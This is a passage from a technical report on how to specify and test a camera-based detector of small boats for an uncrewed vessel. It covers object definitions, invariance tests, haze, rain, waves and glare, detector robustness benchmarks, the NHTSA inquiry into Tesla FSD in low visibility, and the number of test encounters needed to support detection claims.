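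At sea, this works for defining which objects count but not for detecting them. "Anything solid that stands at least 0.5 m out of the water" includes the paddler and the person on the board, so nobody has to decide whether a board is a vessel. But a wave crest can also stand half a metre high, and at 810 m the camera has only a few pixels to distinguish it from a solid object. That still takes a learned detector, and nobody has specified how it responds to those pixels.

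The argument is therefore stronger against a definition based on images than against one based on boats, which a tester can measure. Salay and Czarnecki would object that "hull" is no better defined than "vessel", just as their description of a pedestrian relies on "leg" and "torso", which also need defining. They call this the grounding problem. It does not matter in a trial, where people can inspect the boat, but it matters if the software has to check during a voyage whether an object meets the definition.

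### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, a set of constraints that every correct answer must satisfy even though they don't determine every answer. Developers can use these constraints to choose training data, to train the system, or to check its output while it runs. For the uncrewed boat, one such constraint is that a vessel must touch the water. On a flat sea, a box whose lower edge is well above the horizon can't be a vessel, so the software could reject many birds and aircraft by this rule alone.

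Another kind of constraint is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the answer the same:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

where I is an image, F the detector and g the change. If g repaints a white hull red, the detector should still report the boat. A developer can test this for hundreds of recorded images without having defined "boat" at all.

The change must not be so large that the boat actually becomes invisible. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set this limit by experiment. They altered photographs in eight ways, including contrast, brightness, colour, blur and artificial frost, and asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in them. They measured each alteration by how much it reduced a standard image-quality score, on a scale from 0 for no visible loss towards 1. For frost, people's recognition held up for visual changes of up to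 0.84, so a vision system's accuracy should not drop for changes up to that size either. Hu and colleagues then checked 13 image classifiers against such requirements and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

This specification provides a number and a test for a class that nobody has defined. It would catch a boat detector that fails when the picture is slightly hazy but still clear to a person. However, it compares a system only with itself. A detector that misses all 20 grey inflatables in both the original and the frosted pictures has lost no accuracy on them, so it passes. A detector that never reports anything also gives the same answers on both sets. Hu and colleagues also alter the whole image, so the hull and the sea change together, and their method doesn't add types of object missing from the originals.

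Partial specifications are thus useful for exposing faults, but meeting them does not show that the system detects small vessels. The assurance case also needs an absolute detection rate, measured on real boats of the kinds it covers.

### Why success with one target may not carry over

Radar physics allows one reference target to represent many boats, but a learned detector may respond to anything that distinguished boats from water in its training images, such as hull texture, a white wake or a harbour wall in the background. Two boats of equal size and contrast can differ in all of these.

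Tests of car braking show that appearance can have a large effect. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road at night. The mannequin wore black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips placed to show how a body moves, or white. Illumination at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux. The Mazda CX-5 hit the mannequin in 88% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

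The target's size and shape never changed, but the cars responded differently depending on its clothing. The Mazda braked better for black clothing as the road lighting increased, and the Honda slowed somewhat for black or white clothing under the lamps. Neither car slowed at all for the reflective strips, even though these are meant to make a person easier for drivers to see. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which published the study, called this "untenable" because cyclists and road workers wear such clothes for safety.

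If the testers had used only a mannequin in black, they would have concluded that the Mazda improves with more light, and might have expected it to do better still with reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey could not tell whether the sensors or the software caused the weakness, and the trials measured braking, which also depends on how cautiously the car acts on what it detects. The Subaru's result shows that the weakness isn't inevitable, but a maritime developer has good reason to repeat the experiment because liferafts and many lifejackets also carry reflective tape.

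Rarity in the training data is another possible reason for failure. Yao, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *WaterScenes*, collected 54,120 images from a small uncrewed boat on rivers, lakes and canals around Suzhou in China. Of the 202,807 labelled objects, 10,819 were boats and only 374, or 0.18%, were kayaks. The images come at two per second, so all those with kayaks in them would make about three minutes of film. Five detectors that used only the camera reached these average precisions, with an IoU of at least 0.5 counting as correct:

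| Class | Labelled objects | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 10,819 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| Sailor (a person aboard) | 8,036 | 75.6 | 82.1 |
| Kayak | 374 | 58.4 | 76.1 |

Kayaks are smaller than boats, so size rather than rarity could explain the gap. But sailors are also small and return even fewer radar points than kayaks, and all five detectors scored higher on sailors, which appear over twenty times as often in the training data. This suggests that rarity plays a part, though people may simply be easier to recognise. The evidence is also thin, because Yao and colleagues kept a tenth of the data for testing, which would leave only about 37 kayaks. Adding radar raised one detector's score for kayaks from 62.5% to 77.9% but its score for boats only from 90.8% to 91.2%, so a second sensor may be most useful for types that are rare in the training data.

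Žust and colleagues varied only the training data for one network. They tested it each time on the same LaRS images, so the size, shape and colour of the obstacles did not change, and they counted an obstacle as found if the network marked more than 70% of its area. The network found 80.4% of the obstacles after training on LaRS and 57.2% after training on 549 images of rivers. Part of that drop must come from the small number of images. But training on two older collections combined, with about 2,000 images compared with about 2,600 in the LaRS training set, still gave only 67.5%.

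Overall scores can hide such weaknesses. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) describes a detector for satellite images that assigns the wrong type to one in seven of the vessels it finds. Its score for naming types averages only the ten most common types, which make up 91% of the test vessels, because rare types are hard to measure. That is reasonable when the aim is to reduce the data a satellite must send down. In an assurance case, however, the remaining 9% might be the vessels that matter most, so the developer should report how many of each type the test contained, even when there are too few to give a reliable rate.

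### Hulls of 3 to 10 m, of any colour

In the example, the third clause covers boats of any colour with a hull 3 to 10 m long that shows at least 0.5 m above the water. An assessor can check the length and height with a tape measure. The grey inflatable just qualifies, and so does the yacht. The boat under tow also qualifies, and the specification should count it separately from the boat towing it, because a system that reports only the towing boat might steer between the two and into the towline.

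The other four objects fall outside the clause. The kayak's hull and the paddleboard are too low, the half-sunk dinghy shows only 20 cm, and the raft has no hull. Hitting any of them could kill someone, so the assurance case still has to cover them, perhaps with a separate requirement at a shorter distance and lower speed, or by keeping the uncrewed boat out of waters where people paddle. If the system reports a kayak that is really there, the report doesn't count as a false alarm.

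The clause makes the first two much harder to meet. A 3 m hull that is 1.4 m wide and half a metre high covers about 6 by 2 pixels when seen bow-on at 810 m, a third of the area that the original open boat covers. By the Johnson criteria, an attentive person would notice something that small only about half the time. The developer may need a longer lens, or a slower boat with a shorter required range. At the other end of the class, many 10 m boats can exceed the 15 knots that the 810 m allows for.

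"Any colour" could mean that the 95% in the second clause applies to the whole mix of boats or to each colour separately. Suppose 4% of the boats in the area are grey, and the system misses all of them but confirms 99.5% of the others. Its overall rate is 95.5%, so it passes under the first reading and fails under the second. Readers would expect the second, which is also the only one that protects people in grey boats.

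On that reading, a single colour that the system regularly misses is enough to refute the claim. The developer can't test every paint, but can test the colours most likely to cause trouble: white, black, a grey close to the local sea, orange, and a hull in two contrasting colours. The claim also covers the white hull against the pale sea, with a contrast of 0.02, where a camera may have almost nothing to detect. The developer could exclude such cases by setting a minimum contrast, but the uncrewed boat could still meet those hulls. Either the limit would have to become part of the conditions in which the boat may operate, or the boat would need a sensor that doesn't depend on visible light.

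The specification now requires the system to confirm a boat by the time it is 810 m away in at least 95% of encounters, and to raise at most one false alarm per hour under way. The detection requirement covers boats of any colour that have a hull 3 to 10 m long, show at least 0.5 m above the water and approach head-on in plain view. The 95% applies to each colour separately.

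## Weather, waves and light

Under the example's specification so far, a developer could test on a calm, bright day and then send the boat out in rain. The specification needs limits on operating conditions, each stated as a quantity that someone can measure at sea. Visibility in kilometres and the sun's height in degrees are well established, but there is no agreed measure for spray on a lens.

### Visibility and the haze formula

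Meteorological visibility is roughly the greatest distance at which a person can make out a large dark object against the sky at the horizon. Meteorologists use the term "fog" when visibility falls below 1 km.

Haze affects an image in two ways. It removes part of the light coming from the boat, and it scatters daylight into the camera from the air in between (airlight). *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* gives the usual model, known as Koschmieder's law, as

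g = f × t + A × (1 − t)

where g is the brightness that the camera records, f the brightness without haze, A the airlight and t the transmission, the share of the boat's light that arrives. In uniform haze, t falls exponentially with distance. If visibility V is the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast with the horizon sky, then, because e^(−3.912) = 0.02,

t = exp(−3.912 × R / V)

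where R is the distance to the boat. At 810 m, a boat keeps about 21% of its contrast in 2 km visibility and 73% in 10 km. Many weather services define visibility by 5% instead of 2%, which changes the constant to about 3.0 and the first result to 30%. The specification should therefore state which definition it uses.

The formula assumes that the haze is equally thick all the way to the boat, that the same daylight falls on the whole path, and that light scattered more than once doesn't blur the outline. It also assumes that the boat stands against the horizon sky, which is as bright as the airlight and so looks the same with or without haze. This last assumption fails in the example, because a camera 3 m above the water sees a low hull against the sea. Haze brightens the dark sea, and the contrast falls much further than the formula suggests. The table takes the white hull and the dark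 sea from the section on colour (1,270 and 300 cd/m²) and assumes an airlight of 3,000 cd/m²:

| Visibility (km) | Share of the brightness difference left at 810 m | Contrast of white hull with dark sea |
|---|---|---|
| No haze | 100% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.01 |

In 2 km visibility, the white hull has only about a fortieth of its clear-air contrast. If the camera records brightness in 256 equal steps and the sea is near the middle of the scale, the hull differs from the sea by about ten steps. The grey hull, whose contrast was 0.06 in clear air, differs by a fifth of a step, so the camera effectively doesn't record it. A developer who wants to claim detection of hulls of "any colour" in visibility down to 2 km will probably need a second sensor.

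A single visibility figure also does not capture differences between places or viewing directions. A station on shore may report 5 km while a fog bank lies between the two boats. Haze scatters more light into a camera pointed towards the sun, so contrast can be much lower in that direction than in another at the same visibility.

### Rain and spray on the lens

A specification can give rain in millimetres per hour, as IMO's radar standard does. Rain reduces contrast, as haze does, and also leaves streaks across the image. A drop falling at 7 m per second travels 3.5 cm during a 5-millisecond exposure. At 3 m from the example's camera, its streak is 39 pixels long, nearly ten times the height of the open boat at 810 m. The rainfall rate doesn't specify the size of the drops or the camera's exposure time. Drizzle can reduce visibility more than a shower of large drops at the same rate, and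 a longer exposure makes the streaks longer.

Water on the lens impairs detection more than water in the air because it stays there. A drop bends light and is far out of focus, so it smears part of the scene. A specification is more useful if it limits how long any part of the view may stay blocked than if it limits the share of the lens that drops cover, because even a small share can hide a boat that is 8 pixels wide. A tester can check the time limit by throwing a bucket of seawater at the camera and timing how long the wiper or air jet takes to clear it.

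### Waves

Sea state 3 means a significant wave height of 0.5 to 1.25 m. Significant wave height is the average height, from trough to crest, of the highest third of the waves. Individual waves can be nearly twice that height.

The third clause covers hulls that show as little as 0.5 m above the water. At 810 m, a camera 3 m up looks almost along the surface, so a crest just in front of the hull hides everything below the height of that crest. In regular waves 0.5 m high, the top of the lowest hull stays just visible in a trough because it is level with the crests. In regular waves 1.25 m high, the hull is completely hidden about half the time. Sea state 3 therefore includes seas in which the boat always stays partly visible and seas that hide it every few seconds.

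Waves that hide a boat make the confirmation rule of 15 hits in 30 images harder to meet. Suppose the boat is drifting and the waves hide it for 2 seconds out of every 4. A 3-second window then contains at most 20 images that show it. If a detector reports the boat in 60% of those images, independently each time, it reaches 15 hits in 13% of the windows that contain all 20, compared with 90% of windows in a calm. The developer could use a longer window, but the uncrewed boat gets 10 m closer with each extra second. The first clause also needs a small correction, because it covers boats "in plain view" and a developer could argue that a boat in a trough isn't. The specification should say that only land, structures and other vessels can take a boat out of plain view.

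Waves also produce whitecaps, which a detector may mistake for boats. The example's camera covers about half a square kilometre of sea out to 1,000 m. If foam covers 0.3% of that area in patches of 2 square metres, about 800 whitecaps are in view at once. If each lasts 3 seconds, more than 900,000 form in an hour, and the second clause allows the system to confirm at most one of them as a vessel. Wakes can also cause missed detections. An open boat at 15 knots may show more white water than hull, so a detector trained mostly on moving boats may rely on the wake and miss the same boat when it drifts.

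Third, waves move the camera. A pitch of 1 degree shifts the image in the example by 58 pixels, while the waterline of a boat at 810 m is 12 pixels below the horizon. Software that uses the waterline to calculate distance must therefore locate the horizon in every image. Movement during the exposure also smears the image. If the camera pitches at 10 degrees per second, a 5-millisecond exposure smears it by about 3 pixels, more than the height of a half-metre hull at 810 m.

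Sea state does not predict this movement well, because the same waves toss a 6 m boat and barely move a 60 m ship. Sea state also gives only wave height. A long swell and a short chop can have the same height, but the swell hides a hull for longer at a time, while the chop produces more whitecaps. A careful specification would add the wave period and a limit on the uncrewed boat's own roll and pitch.

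### Sun, glare and darkness

Two angles describe the sun's position, its height above the horizon and its direction relative to the camera. Both can be calculated from the time and the boat's position and heading. If the boat's courses are spread evenly round the compass, the sun's direction falls within the camera's 60-degree view one-sixth of the time. When the sun is low and ahead, its reflection forms a band of glitter on the water up to the horizon, and hulls within that band appear as silhouettes among bright flashes.

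The share of saturated pixels (those at the maximum value the camera can record) measures glare more directly than the sun's angles do, because cloud may cover the sun and waves change the width of the glitter. But the share doesn't show where those pixels are. In a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel image, a saturated band 20 pixels high along the whole horizon is less than 1% of the picture, but it covers the part where a boat at 810 m would appear.

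The amount of light falling on a surface is measured in lux. Full sunlight gives about 100,000 lux and a clear sky at sunset a few hundred. In dim light, a camera can use a longer exposure, which increases the motion blur from waves, or amplify the signal, which also amplifies noise. Photons arrive at random, so even in a perfect camera, reducing the light to a hundredth reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to a tenth.

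A lux value does not describe the lamps in a scene. After dark, the system may have to find a white light or a handheld torch among the lights of a town. Either target looks nothing like a hull in daylight, so a night claim needs its own definition of the object as well as a lower lux limit.

### Sweep widths in search and rescue

Search-and-rescue planners have long specified objects and weather together. Their measure is the sweep width, which describes how well a searcher detects a given object in given conditions. It is found by recording the share of objects that searchers sight at each distance to the side of their track. The figures below are invented to show the calculation for a small boat:

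| Distance to the side (nautical miles) | Sighted in a calm | Sighted among whitecaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 60% | 25% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 25% | 5% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 5% | 0% |
| Sweep width | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The sweep width is the sum of each share times the width of its band, doubled to include both sides of the track. In calm conditions, it is 1.8 nautical miles. A searcher who sighted every boat within 0.9 nautical miles on either side, and none beyond, would find the same number of boats. Whitecaps halve the width, so the table would list 1.8 for this boat and a whitecap correction of 0.5.

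Search planners' tables are based on observations of this kind. In *Empirical Sweep Width Analysis (Air to Surface)*, Richardson checked the table that the U.S. Coast Guard and other services used for air searches. He sorted 3,861 sightings by vessel size, aircraft altitude, visibility, wind, swell height and cloud cover, and produced a revised table with corrections for whitecaps and cloud. Such tables are also made for use on boats, and Atlantic Pacific's *Rescue Boat Operator Search Cards* (2018) include one.

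The layout suits a detection specification because a reader can't look up a boat without also choosing the weather. The values don't apply to a learned detector because they describe human searchers. A sweep width also combines all distances in one number, so it can't show whether anyone sighted the boat by 810 m. Richardson worked from reports of sightings, which left out boats that nobody saw. In later trials, researchers anchored targets at known positions and counted the misses too. They also studied factors including target colour and the sun's height. A developer testing a learned detector should do the same.

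### How detectors cope with degraded images

Learned detectors have no comparable table based on trials at sea. The nearest public equivalent uses artificially degraded photographs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, trained detectors from four families on clean pictures of shipping and tested them on pictures with 25 kinds of corruption. These included weather, blur, noise, occlusion and six mixtures, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, the score is

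(average mAP over the five severities / mAP on clean images) × 100%

with an IoU of at least 0.5 counting as a match. A score of 95% means that the detector kept 95% of its clean performance, and not that it found 95% of the ships. The table gives scores for four of the 13 detectors on SeaShips, a collection of photographs taken from the shore. YOLOv8n and YOLOv8x are the smallest and largest of one family.

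| Corruption | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8x | NanoDet-Plus-m | RT-DETR-R50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 95.0 | 98.2 | 72.5 | 99.4 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 75.5 |
| Snow | 59.3 | 74.9 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| Sun glare | 95.5 | 96.7 | 92.0 | 95.7 |
| Motion blur | 98.3 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Occlusion | 86.3 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| Gaussian noise, as in low light | 76.1 | 83.7 | 56.5 | 87.1 |
| Drops on the lens | 98.3 | 99.3 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
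| Low contrast | 57.0 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 93.8 |
| Low contrast with drops | 40.5 | 52.4 | 25.9 | 67.9 |

RT-DETR-R50 performed far better than the other detectors at low contrast but worst in rain, so a developer needs to know which kind of bad weather to expect before choosing a detector. Larger models generally kept more of their score on corrupted images. Averaged over all 25 corruptions, YOLOv8n kept 79.1% of its score and YOLOv8x kept 85.4%, although the two scored the same on clean images. YOLOv8x processed 56 images per second on the test hardware and YOLOv8n processed 153, both well above the frame rate of the example's camera.

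The last three rows show that two mild-looking problems can lower a score more together than their separate effects predict. Drops alone lowered YOLOv8n's score by less than 2%, and low contrast alone lowered it by 43%. If the two effects multiplied, the model would keep 56% of its score with both, but it kept only 40.5%. Overcast, rainy weather can easily bring both at once.

These figures probably understate the losses for small boats. SeaShips consists largely of cargo and passenger ships, with fishing boats as the smallest type, and Wang and colleagues found that missed detections were particularly common among smaller objects. Motion blur may have caused so little loss because a few pixels of smear barely change the image of a large ship, but can erase a hull 2 pixels high. The simulated glare is also easier for a detector than real glitter, because it is a bright disc with four rays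 at the upper edge of a ship's box and leaves most of the water unchanged.

### Synthetic and real fog

YOLOv8n kept 95% of its score in fog but only 57% in low contrast, which is odd because fog makes boats hard to see mainly by lowering their contrast. This is probably because the severities of the two corruptions are not on a common physical scale. Wang and colleagues took both from ImageNet-C, an earlier benchmark for everyday photographs. Its fog is a random cloudy pattern laid over the whole picture, regardless of how far away each object is. In real fog, a buoy at 50 m may be clear while a boat at 800 m has vanished. A developer therefore can't use a result for "fog, severity 3" to support a claim about detection at a stated visibility, such as 2 km. The synthetic rain has the same weakness, since its severity is set by the number of streaks per picture (2,000 to 4,500) and not by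 millimetres per hour.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which improvements on synthetic corruptions carried over to real images, but they call for studies of how far this holds on the water. Their own evidence is thin. Detectors trained on a Singapore collection that includes real fog did better in synthetic fog than detectors trained on Belgian waterways, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training on real fog helped. But YOLOv8n did better still on SeaShips, at 95.0% compared with 90.2% for Singapore, and they do not report real fog in SeaShips.

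A developer can make synthetic fog more realistic by using the haze formula to calculate t separately for each pixel at a stated visibility. The software can work out the distance to each patch of sea from how far below the horizon it appears in the image, and the distance to the test boat is known from satellite positioning. The result would still lack fog banks, condensation on the lens and a real camera's automatic exposure changes.

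Synthetic fog is most useful for finding faults without waiting for the weather, much as Hu and colleagues used artificial frost. To support a claim about real fog or mist, the developer needs at least some real encounters at measured visibilities, with the same boats and distances as in the simulation. If the simulated and real detection rates agree at several visibilities, the developer can reasonably use simulation to estimate the rates at visibilities between them. Without this comparison, a high detection rate in simulation supports a claim about synthetic fog only.

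### Tesla's driving system in reduced visibility

A system may also fail to recognise that conditions have become too poor for it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether this happens with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. It opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By the time it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

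According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD includes software that should detect when its cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have gone unreported because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them.

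In July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for figures that resemble a detection specification. They include the system's maximum detection and classification distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with a measure of severity such as visibility range or fog density. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility after an obscurity comes into view, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. Tesla must also confirm or correct several public statements, including chief executive Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which is as hard to test as "detects small vessels".

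Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation was still open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that it covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA has alleged a defect but has not yet established one. Tesla can at least require a driver to watch the road and take over, but the uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to warn.

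### The fourth clause and how the boat can check it

In the example, the fourth clause limits the claim to visibility of at least 2 km (by the 2% definition), sea state 3 or below, and the sun above the horizon. These limits exclude fog and night. The clause sets no separate limits on rain, spray or glare, so the claim still covers a shower that leaves 2 km of visibility and a low sun straight ahead. If the developer can't reach the 95% detection rate in such cases, the clause needs more limits.

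The boat can check the sun's height with a clock, its satellite position and an almanac. A motion sensor can record how far the hull rises and falls, and software can estimate the significant wave height from this motion. The estimate needs about a hundred waves, or around seven minutes if they arrive every 4 seconds, so the boat may be in sea state 4 for some time before the software reports it.

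Visibility is harder to check. A common type of sensor shines a beam through a small volume of air and measures how much light the droplets scatter. It reports visibility in kilometres but samples only the air next to the boat. It can't detect a fog bank until the boat is inside it, and at 20 knots the boat reaches a bank 2 km ahead in just over three minutes. The software can also look for objects at known positions, such as charted buoys or ships that broadcast their position. If the camera detects a ship 2 km ahead, the air in that direction is probably clear enough, though a ship is much easier to see than an open boat. If the software can't find an object that should be in view, the boat should slow down without waiting to find out whether the cause is fog, a wet lens or a fault in the detector. On open water with no such object nearby, this check is unavailable, and the boat needs radar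 or some other way to detect fog ahead (see "Whether meeting the specification establishes the claim" for monitors that detect departure from the limits).

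## Testing the conditions in combination

Each clause of the example's specification covers a range, such as hulls of 3 to 10 m or sea states 0 to 3. Some failures occur only when particular values are combined. A developer would miss these by testing the ranges one at a time, for example by trying boats of different lengths in calm water and then taking one boat out in larger waves.

### Interactions between factors

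A white boat stands out on a calm, dark sea because nothing else there is bright. Among whitecaps it is one bright patch among many. A grey boat is a little harder to detect in the calm but looks less like foam. Invented per-encounter detection rates might look like this:

| Boat | Calm | Whitecaps |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99% | 62% |
| Grey | 96% | 93% |

Suppose the developer starts with the grey boat in calm water, which the system confirms in 96% of encounters. Painting the boat white raises the rate by 3 points, and taking the grey boat out among whitecaps lowers it by 3 points. If the two effects added up, the rate for a white boat among whitecaps would be 96%, but it is 62%. Colour and sea state interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A developer who happened to start with the white boat would have found this problem.

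The robustness benchmark in the previous section showed an interaction, since drops on the lens did far more damage in low contrast than on their own. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, looked for interactions systematically, though in models that answer questions about photographs rather than in detectors. They altered each photograph in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the wording of each question in five ways, such as typing errors, all at four strengths. This gave 40 single alterations and 400 combinations of a photograph alteration with a question alteration. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single alterations, but it failed at least one combination on 155 of them, or 29%.

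Part of this gap must come from the number of attempts, because 400 combinations offer ten times as many chances to fail as 40 single alterations. Even so, passing every single-factor test did not mean that the model could handle the combinations.

### Counting the test cells

A test cell is one combination of values of the specified factors. To list the cells, a developer has to cut each continuous quantity into a few steps, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out. For the example, a fairly coarse division would be:

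| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Distance by which the system must confirm the boat | 460, 640, 810, 990, 1,160 m | 5 |
| Hull length | 3, 5, 7, 10 m | 4 |
| Colour | white, black, grey, orange, blue, two contrasting colours | 6 |
| Shape | open boat, inflatable, cabin boat, yacht with sails down | 4 |
| Sea state | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Visibility | 2 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 10, over 10 km | 4 |
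| Light | low sun ahead, low sun behind, high sun, overcast | 4 |

The specification itself needs only the 810 m, but the other distances would let the developer reuse the results at other speeds. The number of cells is

5 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 30,720

Some of these cells hardly exist, such as those with a 3 m yacht. But the table leaves out factors that may matter, including rain, the uncrewed boat's rolling and whether anyone is visible aboard the other boat. One more factor with three values would bring the total to 92,160.

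### Encounters needed to show a 95% rate

If a system's true detection rate is 95%, the chance that it confirms the boat in all of n encounters is 0.95ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a trial that an inadequate system would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The trial therefore needs 59 encounters without a miss. If the tester allows one miss, the condition becomes

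0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

and the smallest n that satisfies it is 93. The tester has to choose the number of allowed misses beforehand. Extending the trial after a miss gives a poor system extra chances to pass.

The 95% confidence describes the test procedure and not the probability that this particular system is good enough. It protects the buyer from a poor system but does little to protect the developer of a good one:

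| Misses allowed | Encounters | Chance of passing if the true rate is 97% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 37% | 96% |

For higher rates, the number of encounters needed without a miss is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate the tester will accept. Showing a 99% detection rate takes 299 encounters. Pai's limit for airport signs, 2 missed in 10,000, would take about 15,000 approaches.

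Testing every cell of the example with 59 encounters takes 30,720 × 59 = 1,812,480 encounters. If each approach lasts five minutes, including the return to the start, a crew can complete 96 in an eight-hour day and would need about 52 years. Scoring each approach at all five distances reduces the total to about 362,000 approaches, or ten years. Both estimates assume that the crew never has to wait for the right weather. If the system's true detection rate were 99% in every cell, about 13,700 of the 30,720 cells would still show at least one miss by chance.

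The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Fifty-nine consecutive images of one boat are not independent, and fifty-nine approaches by the same boat in one afternoon are only slightly better. Suppose one white boat in ten, perhaps because of an unusual hull, is never detected, and the rest always are. If the tester uses one randomly chosen white boat for every approach, the system has a 90% chance of passing, although its true detection rate is only 90%. With 59 separately chosen white boats, the chance falls to 0.2%.

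Survey statisticians estimate this loss with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of encounters, m the number per boat and ρ the correlation between results for the same boat. Sixty encounters with ten boats, six each, are worth only about 17 independent ones if ρ is 0.5.

The second assumption is that the sample represents the encounters the claim covers. Test crews prefer dry days and boats they can borrow. A detection rate from such a trial applies only to those conditions and boats, however many encounters the trial includes.

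### Average and worst-case claims

A 95% rate can be an average over many cells or a minimum for each of them. The average over expected use weights each cell by how often it occurs. The table gives invented figures for three kinds of conditions in two places where the uncrewed boat might work:

| Conditions | Missed encounters | Share of encounters in a sheltered bay | Share on an open coast |
|---|---|---|---|
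| Calm, clear | 1% | 70% | 40% |
| Moderate waves | 4% | 25% | 35% |
| Whitecaps and low sun | 40% | 5% | 25% |

In the bay, the system misses 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.7% of boats, so its average detection rate is 96.3%. On the open coast, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 11.8% and an average detection rate of 88.2%. The detector is the same in both places, but a claim about its average detection rate that was true in the bay would be false after the owner moved the boat to the open coast.

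An average can also hide a total failure, as with the grey inflatables that the detector never reported. If a system misses every boat in 1% of encounters and detects 99% of the boats in the rest, its average detection rate is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%. A random trial of 59 encounters has a 55% chance of including none of that 1%. Averages can make scattered failures look harmless too. In the experiment with altered photographs and questions, only 0.5% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers to the combinations were wrong, but those errors were spread across 29% of the questions.

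A claim that the rate is at least 95% in every cell would rule out such gaps. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly advise developers to use a worst-case figure, if possible, when the chance of a miss depends on weather, time of day or speed. Testing only the cell with the smallest hull, the roughest sea and the thickest haze may not find that figure, because the hardest value of one factor can depend on the others. For example, going by the contrast figures in the earlier sections, a white hull at 810 m is harder to see against a pale sea in clear air (a contrast of 0.02) than against a dark sea in 2 km visibility (0.08). Similarly, Wan and Wang found that, of the questions Qwen2.5-VL also answered correctly under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, it got 14% wrong under some milder combination.

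A third form of claim specifies both an average detection rate and a floor, which is a minimum rate for each of several named groups. The example's specification already takes this form, since the 95% applies to each colour separately.

| Form of claim | What the developer must know | Encounters without a miss | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on average over expected use | How often each kind of encounter occurs | 59 | Any rare group |
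| 95% for each of six colours | The same within each colour, and which groups to name | 354 | White boats among whitecaps |
| 95% in every cell | All the factors that matter | 1,812,480 | Differences within a cell |

The floor is the most practical of the three if the developer names the right groups. A group that nobody thought of, such as boats with reflective tape, is covered only by the average.

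### Pairwise combinations

Software testers often use a covering array to reduce the number of combinations they test. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. With t = 2, the tests cover all pairs. The seven factors in the example have 410 pairs of values, such as "white" with "sea state 3", and each test cell covers 21 of them. Six colours and five distances form 30 pairs, so the array needs at least 30 cells, and about 30 are enough to cover the other pairs too. At 59 encounters per cell, 30 cells require 1,770 encounters.

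The method assumes that failures depend on only a few factors. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), studies of real software show that combinations of two to four factors expose more than 90% of failures. The paper describes covering arrays as a good fit for neural-network object detectors, but it recommends adding random tests because a fault can depend on more factors than the array covers.

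However, evidence from conventional software may not apply well to a detector. A program that mishandles two inputs together will usually fail every time they occur together, so one test is enough. A detector that confirms white boats among whitecaps 62% of the time will pass a single test more often than not. Pairwise arrays also omit most combinations of three or more conditions. Colour, length and sea state form 96 combinations, and 30 cells can include at most 30 of them.

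Wan and Wang tested this more directly with learned models. They treated the kind and strength of each alteration as four factors and built 64 pairwise arrays of 25 combinations. On average, an array found 53% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for the newer Qwen3-VL. With the same number of tests, trying the strongest alterations first found 65% and 68%, and ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80% for both. Developers can therefore probably choose better cells by using an earlier detector's test results than by using a pairwise array.

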